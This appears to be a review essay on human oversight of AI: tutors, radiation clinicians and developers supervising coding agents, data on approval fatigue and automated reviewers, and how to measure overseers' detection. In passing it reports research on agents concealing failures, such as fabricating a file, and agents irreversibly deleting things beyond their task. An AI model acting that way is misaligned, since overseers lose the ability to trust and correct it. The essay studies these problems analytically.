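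The questionnaire's wording helps to explain this. For mastery, tutors rated whether the task gave them information about their performance, whether colleagues gave them feedback, and whether they had clear goals. No item covered whether their comments changed the assistant. A tutor who had just received a feedback inbox had good reason to give a higher rating, even if nothing had changed for students.

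Tutors spoke warmly of peer sharing, but seven of the eight rated relatedness, by contrast, the same as before or lower. The two relatedness items covered affecting other people's lives and having the chance to get to know others. Faas and colleagues suspect that the new page made tutors notice how little contact the job otherwise offered. A simpler explanation may be that the tutors already met one another every week, so a page for sharing odd conversations gave them little reason to change either answer.

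The tutors came to rate the work as somewhat less tolerable. They were students themselves, and both their courses and their tutoring became more demanding towards the end of term, so the new interface may not have contributed to the drop.

The end of term is one of several complications. No comparison group kept the old interface, so mastery might have risen anyway. All six changes came together, so the ratings can't show which ones helped. The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, so novelty may have mattered, and some may have been polite about features the researchers had built for them. Their remarks about particular features are therefore more informative than the ratings.

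The researchers also studied how the work felt to the tutors rather than how well it protected students. They didn't count how many poor replies the tutors noticed or missed, so the study doesn't show whether tutors who enjoy the filter catch more errors or fewer.

### Whether an interface can supply the missing impact

Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot give overseers a sense of impact if their interventions have no working link to the system's behaviour and to the people it affects. They call the missing sense of impact in such cases "not an interface problem but an oversight problem".

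This is clearly right for most of the term, when the tutors' comments had no effect and a screen that made them feel effective would have misled them. The tutors lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and only the lecturer could give it to them. Even the change meant to demonstrate their impact was made outside the interface.

The study provides less evidence about cases where tutors' comments do change the assistant but tutors can't see it. For example, if a tutor writes that the assistant reveals the answer too early and the course team rewrites the assistant's instructions the following week, the screen could show the comment beside the new instruction, along with a hint from before the change and one from after it. Faas and colleagues expect that more frequent changes and feedback would improve mastery substantially. Their narrower conclusion is therefore that designers can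 show tutors the effect of their comments only if the organisation has agreed to let those comments change the assistant.

Creating the link is hard because the tutors' comments contradicted each other. One tutor even saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. If half the tutors want fuller hints and half want shorter ones, somebody has to choose between them before the instructions can be rewritten. Even a majority vote would be a decision about what good teaching is. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and let them discuss it, but the teaching team still has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. The tutors asked for a standard so that the outcome would be fair.

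One of the few things tutors liked was learning from the conversations. Faas and colleagues also caution that tutors who pick up ideas from the assistant about how to explain statistics may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

### A year with AI in a cancer clinic

Unlike the tutors, clinicians who review an AI's treatment plans have a direct effect, because they can change a plan before a patient receives it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) found that this didn't protect them from a problem that develops more slowly.

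Researchers studied the first 12 months of an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group with five sites. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The software drafted each plan, which clinicians then reviewed and adjusted. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, medical physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people thought aloud while they worked.

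The software did well on the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, and told the researchers that the AI's plan looked "good enough". A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting". He said he used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but that this now happened less often.

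By month 9, at least three dosimetrists reported that they had become slower at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI. They succeeded, but took longer than they used to.

This evidence is weaker than the study's year-long duration might suggest. The exercise was informal, and the researchers give no earlier timings to compare it with. Most of the other evidence is clinicians' self-reports, and there was no comparison group of clinicians who worked without the software. Some quotations are attributed to physicists 13 and 14, although the study lists only 12. Working more slowly by hand also doesn't show that clinicians would overlook a bad plan. The oncologist's remark about his inner alarm is more relevant to oversight, but nobody tested it.

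When participants began to worry, the researchers added a display of notes showing which colleagues had changed earlier plans, when and why. The notes could include information the AI lacked, such as visa restrictions that affected when an international patient could be treated. Managers couldn't see the notes, and clinicians could hide their names. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to approve its plans automatically. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed. The display was in use by month 6, but the dosimetrists still reported slower manual planning by month 9, so it evidently hadn't restored that skill.

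A few clinicians found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another set up a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet is cleverly designed because everyone has to form an opinion before seeing the AI's output.

Participants and researchers also developed questions and safeguards for workplaces. One idea was to flag approvals that take a single click and send those cases for review without the AI. A fast approval may mean the case was easy, so a hospital would need to check how often the flagged cases had a real problem. So far, 17 people in two workshops have tried these ideas, and only on imagined scenarios.

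### How experienced developers check their agents

Software developers have more freedom than clinicians to decide how closely to check an AI's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Almost all used coding agents several times a week in their jobs. They described four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete.
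- They worked out a plan with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones.
- They watched the agent while it worked and stepped in if necessary.
- They reviewed the finished code.

The third kind was rare. Most users never looked through the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, relying instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think small tasks made watching unnecessary, because the agent finished quickly and the result was easier to check. Stepping in didn't work very well. One developer found that new instructions couldn't correct an agent that had gone astray, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. For such users, a good way to restart may be more useful than a pause button.

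The developers talked about reviewing code more than any other kind of oversight, and how thoroughly they did it depended on what the code was for. One developer working on a large system said, "I read every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. They found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they hadn't thought it through themselves. After each correction, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

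To save time, they used four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from a good plan or carries it out badly |
| Trust code that passes its tests | The tests don't cover the faulty part |
| Skim the code, summaries and explanations | The error is small, or the explanation is wrong too |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

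The first two shortcuts also let errors through in the experiments. In the interviews, experienced people describe taking them at work, which suggests that the experimental results weren't just a product of artificial tasks. The last shortcut is the hardest to fix with a better display. One developer said "I reviewed every line and they looked legit" about a feature they had released in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

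Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers need these shortcuts because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, but the researchers had only the developers' own accounts and no record of the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The four kinds of oversight also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work. The tasks were also fairly small. Agents can now work for hours, and a developer who gives one a day's work has more reason to check on it while it runs.

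### What makers of coding agents know about approvals

Companies that sell coding agents can see what very large numbers of users do, but not what they are thinking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. The agent then asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 did so in over 40%.

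Experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong, rather than giving up oversight.

The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise when they stop approving each action, even if they pay no more attention than before. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. In about a third, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and the researchers couldn't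 read the conversations for privacy reasons.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, distinguishes between corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user corrected it several times. The number of interventions, like the number of clicks, is therefore a poor measure of oversight.

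Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because if only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of requests.

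By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits nearly anything a program can do.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people who still saw the requests were reading them. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

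The published counts also show that a person would have added little to the automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a real database. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared, and people with long sessions may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue. The company was also arguing for its decision to make the automated check the default. Its comparison of real sessions also favors the automated check, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and a model judged the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval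 and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

Developers also increasingly divide their attention among several agents. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, found that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of moderately active users. Someone who supervises three agents gets requests from all of them and has to remember what each one was doing.

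Automated checks greatly reduce the number of approval requests that people receive. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The user can read three requests carefully, and these are more likely to need it. But the user never sees the dangerous actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer missed about 10% of those in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by irreversibly deleting something. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who follow this advice will have less practice at reviewing, because the software now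 handles the ordinary requests.

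## Reviews and arguments on whether better interfaces can be enough

A better interface can't easily give overseers more practice at reviewing. Several recent reviews and position papers examine how much interface design can achieve given limits like this one. They draw on many studies instead of running a new one, so they can show patterns that no single experiment could, but the writers choose which studies to cite.

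### How overseeing could wear down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the people who build and deploy agents are making effective oversight harder. They sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs like this:

1. An agent's user has two jobs at once. They want to get a task done, but they also have to approve the agent's actions, judge whether each one is safe and foresee what it might lead to. The requests come so often that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.
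2. The controls serve these users badly. People get plans, reasoning and records of tool use in large quantities and at the agent's pace, but little help in working out why the agent changed course.
3. People who rely on AI lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes, and beginners may never acquire them.
4. Developers may then train the agent on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards smooth and confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

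Fairly good evidence supports the claims about approval fatigue and poor controls. They match decades of research on automation bias, and participants in several agent studies had trouble following what the agent did.

The evidence on fading skills is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite the year-long study of radiation clinics, an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Passi co-wrote both the radiation clinic study and the position paper, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the study.

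Many people in these studies were using AI to do a task rather than overseeing it. Someone who writes an essay with a chatbot may never check an agent's work. The studies suggest that using AI can weaken skills an overseer needs, but they are poor evidence that overseeing AI weakens those skills. The remedy depends on the cause. If people get too little practice at the task, a hospital could have clinicians plan some treatments by hand and leave its oversight arrangements as they are.

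The training step is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues label it a "potential" feedback loop. Parts of it have support, since developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer and trust models that flatter them. But the paper cites no case in which approvals from tired overseers made an agent harder to oversee. The risk depends on what developers count as success, and is lower if they reward an agent for code that still works a month later than if they reward it for every click on "approve".

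Mitchell and colleagues also consider the worse possibility that an agent might hide its failures where it could predict its overseer won't look. This too is speculation, though they cite research in which agents concealed a failure, for example by fabricating a file.

### Supports for the overseer's thinking

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the overseer's mental needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They group their proposals into six kinds:

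| Kind of support | Problem it addresses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Approving without thinking | Record your own decision before seeing the agent's; say what an approval assumes |
| Decision design | Too many requests | Set limits within which the agent may act alone; review related changes as one batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | Attention that fades unnoticed | Flag reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same; plant known errors |
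| Training and exercises | Fading skills | Do the task regularly without AI; learn which errors to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Tiredness | Take enforced breaks; rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reasons to approve | Drop targets for output; choose an overseer who doesn't benefit from approval |

Most of these ideas come from earlier research. Airports, for instance, already use a kind of planted error when they add fake threats to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted error take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

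Two of the monitoring ideas are new. One is to record whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. This second check could provide some of the missing evidence for the feedback loop.

Breaks, rotations and planted errors have a practical advantage over prompts to think harder, because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. The evidence for such prompts is also thin. One of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite in support of them is the experiment on writing plans, in which none of the prompts was clearly better than having no prompt.

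Monitoring also has drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer can use the same data to judge people's performance, and a measure tends to become less useful once people try to score well on it. If a company rewards long reviews, for example, people can leave the window open while doing something else.

The advice to choose an overseer who doesn't benefit from approval is hard to reconcile with how people use agents. Someone who asks an agent to write a report wants the report finished, so by this standard they shouldn't be the one overseeing the agent. A company can assign a second person, but someone at home using an agent to book a holiday usually can't.

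### Three objections to the position paper

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the mental effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show how large the effects are.

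Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who believe that better explanations, records and tools will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools. But tools can't shorten people's shifts. Explanations can also be wrong, and people have to read and weigh them with the same skills that may be fading.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway. They also expect some failures to remain in any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

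None of these replies addresses a more immediate challenge from the field data, in which an automated check stopped dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. If software is that much better at approving individual actions, an organisation might do better to automate that task than to help people do it.

### When an overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that requiring oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

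According to Green, most research suggests that people can't do what these policies expect. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain people who were recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

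This part of the argument depends on evidence that could change. Green also objects that having an overseer gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise have to fix or reject.

The main example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether judges could consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to a fair process. It allowed the tool on condition that judges used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

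Green points out a contradiction here. The score is useful only if it changes some sentences, but then it raises all the court's original worries. If the court didn't trust the tool, it could have insisted on a better one or kept it out of sentencing. It avoided that choice by relying on the judge's discretion.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who supply or adopt a system to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer were at fault for a poor investigation, but the chief and the companies had decided to give them such a system.

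Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users of agents could end up in the same position. They call such people "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Better interfaces don't resolve this objection, and Green thinks they could even strengthen it. If a city used facial recognition to watch one community, an excellent overseer might remove the false matches, which would make it harder for opponents to argue that the surveillance shouldn't happen at all.

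However, Green supports the claim about legitimacy with cases and doesn't compare places that require oversight with places that don't. Wisconsin's court might have allowed COMPAS anyway, with no warnings attached. The argument is also about algorithms that public agencies use to score or identify people. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet isn't using it to make a disputed policy look acceptable, although they can still be blamed if it deletes the wrong column.

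### Transparency built around the machine

Interface designers often respond to poor oversight by showing people more. Samir Passi, who studies how people work with AI, thinks the usual way of doing this makes oversight worse. Passi had already argued in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective oversight of agents isn't currently feasible, partly because their actions are so hard to observe. Passi and Singh build on this argument, saying that many designers start with whatever the system can easily display, such as a scrolling log, instead of what the user has to notice to step in.

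Their example is a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. A system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it. To check its work, a person would have had to read a 7,230-word log, which takes much longer than looking at a map.

People need to check the log as well as the answer, as a case from a biology laboratory shows. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used one fly with a lot of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with another set of flies. The team found the mistake only by examining how the agent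 had worked.

Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few cues that reveal important failures while there is still time to act. The laboratory's lead researcher had such a cue for a different task, working out when a fly's legs were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

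The same task also shows how a good cue can fail. Because some programming languages count from zero and others from one, an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. A selective display is quick to read because it leaves most things out, so its designer has to know which failures to look for. Users of general-purpose agents bring tasks that no designer has foreseen, and few of them know what the data should look like as well as a laboratory does.

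### Change the screen or change the job

Designers can reply to the sceptics that oversight fails for particular reasons, and that they can address those reasons and measure the result. For example, the programmers who missed silent defects often ran the wrong checks, which is a much narrower problem than a general inability to oversee AI. Green accepts that how far design can improve oversight is an "open empirical question", and mentions evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's.

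But a remedy may not work even if it addresses a plausible cause of failure. Passi and Singh advise developers to let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The redesigned trace for Magentic-UI had similar links, and people using it caught no more wrong answers than before. Green also doubts that design can remove the difficulty Bainbridge described, which is that people have to check a machine that outperforms them.

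One reply is that time, authority and staffing matter more than interfaces. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, demand a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They want this work to be a recognised part of somebody's job, with hours set aside for it. They also say organisations should secure access to an agent's records before adopting it, so that access doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill after an accident.

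The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that regulations require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. It also recommends that people regularly practice working without AI, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot, and that institutions take responsibility for this.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Researchers could first run tests with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't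 use until the city council agrees.

This proposal combines the two replies, because the agency needs a designer's experiment to get an institution's permission, and the institution can refuse.

The institutional reply is strongest where overseers lack power. The statistics tutors needed a course team that acted on their comments more than they needed new features. The reply is weaker where people have enough power and time but check the wrong things. An extra hour wouldn't have helped a programmer who spent it rerunning the same example. Organisations also have reasons to prefer the cheaper remedy, since they pay for a new interface once but for a second reviewer every month.

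### Measuring what overseers achieve

Both replies need a way to tell whether oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents up to August 2026, argues that an approval button is easy for a company to show but is little evidence that oversight works. A person who approves a plan can't see an error in a later step, but if shown every step, they may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person can no longer prevent it.

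Zhu and Cai propose measuring five things instead: detection, quality of intervention, time, mental workload and recovery. They don't lay down exactly how to calculate them, but a company whose agent prepares payments to suppliers might ask these questions:

| Measure | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Detection | What share of the wrong payments does the clerk notice? |
| Quality of intervention | Does the clerk correct the account number, or cancel an order that the company needed? |
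| Time | How long does each check take, and does the clerk act before the money leaves? |
| Workload | How much mental effort does checking take, and can the clerk keep it up all day? |
| Recovery | When a wrong payment gets through, does the company get its money back? |

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. A clerk who phones every supplier will catch more errors but take far longer, so managers still have to decide how much time catching errors is worth.

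An invented example shows why the company shouldn't rely on the approval rate. Two clerks each review 1,000 payments in a month, and 20 of each clerk's payments are wrong.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong payments rejected | 5 | 18 |
| Correct payments rejected | 25 | 12 |
| Wrong payments sent | 15 | 2 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Detection rate** | **25%** | **90%** |

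Clerk A lets through three quarters of the errors, but the clerks look equally good on a manager's dashboard. Both approve most payments, as they should with a reliable agent, and both reject 30, so neither seems to be approving everything.

The approval rate hides this because errors are rare. If *e* is the share of payments that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments the clerk rejects, and *f* the share of correct payments the clerk rejects by mistake, then:

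approval rate = 1 − *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*

When the agent's error rate *e* is 2%, a clerk who goes from catching no errors to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. A few extra false alarms would lower it just as much. As the agent improves, the approval rate becomes a poorer measure of how well the clerk is checking.

Overall accuracy is misleading too. Clerk A makes the right decision on 960 of the 1,000 payments, or 96%. Someone who approved them all without looking would score 98% but miss every payment that should have been rejected.

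To calculate the detection rate, the company has to know which payments were wrong, and in ordinary work it may never find out about some of them. It could ask a second person to recheck a random sample, but errors are so rare that the sample would have to be large. Planting errors is more efficient. The company could add fake invoices with altered account numbers and make sure that no money leaves if a clerk approves one.

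Even then, a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a clerk catches five of 20 planted errors, the clerk's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. If a team catches 50 of 200, the range narrows to about 19% to 32%, but this describes the team and not any one clerk. The company also has to keep the planted errors rare and realistic, so that clerks don't start watching for tests.
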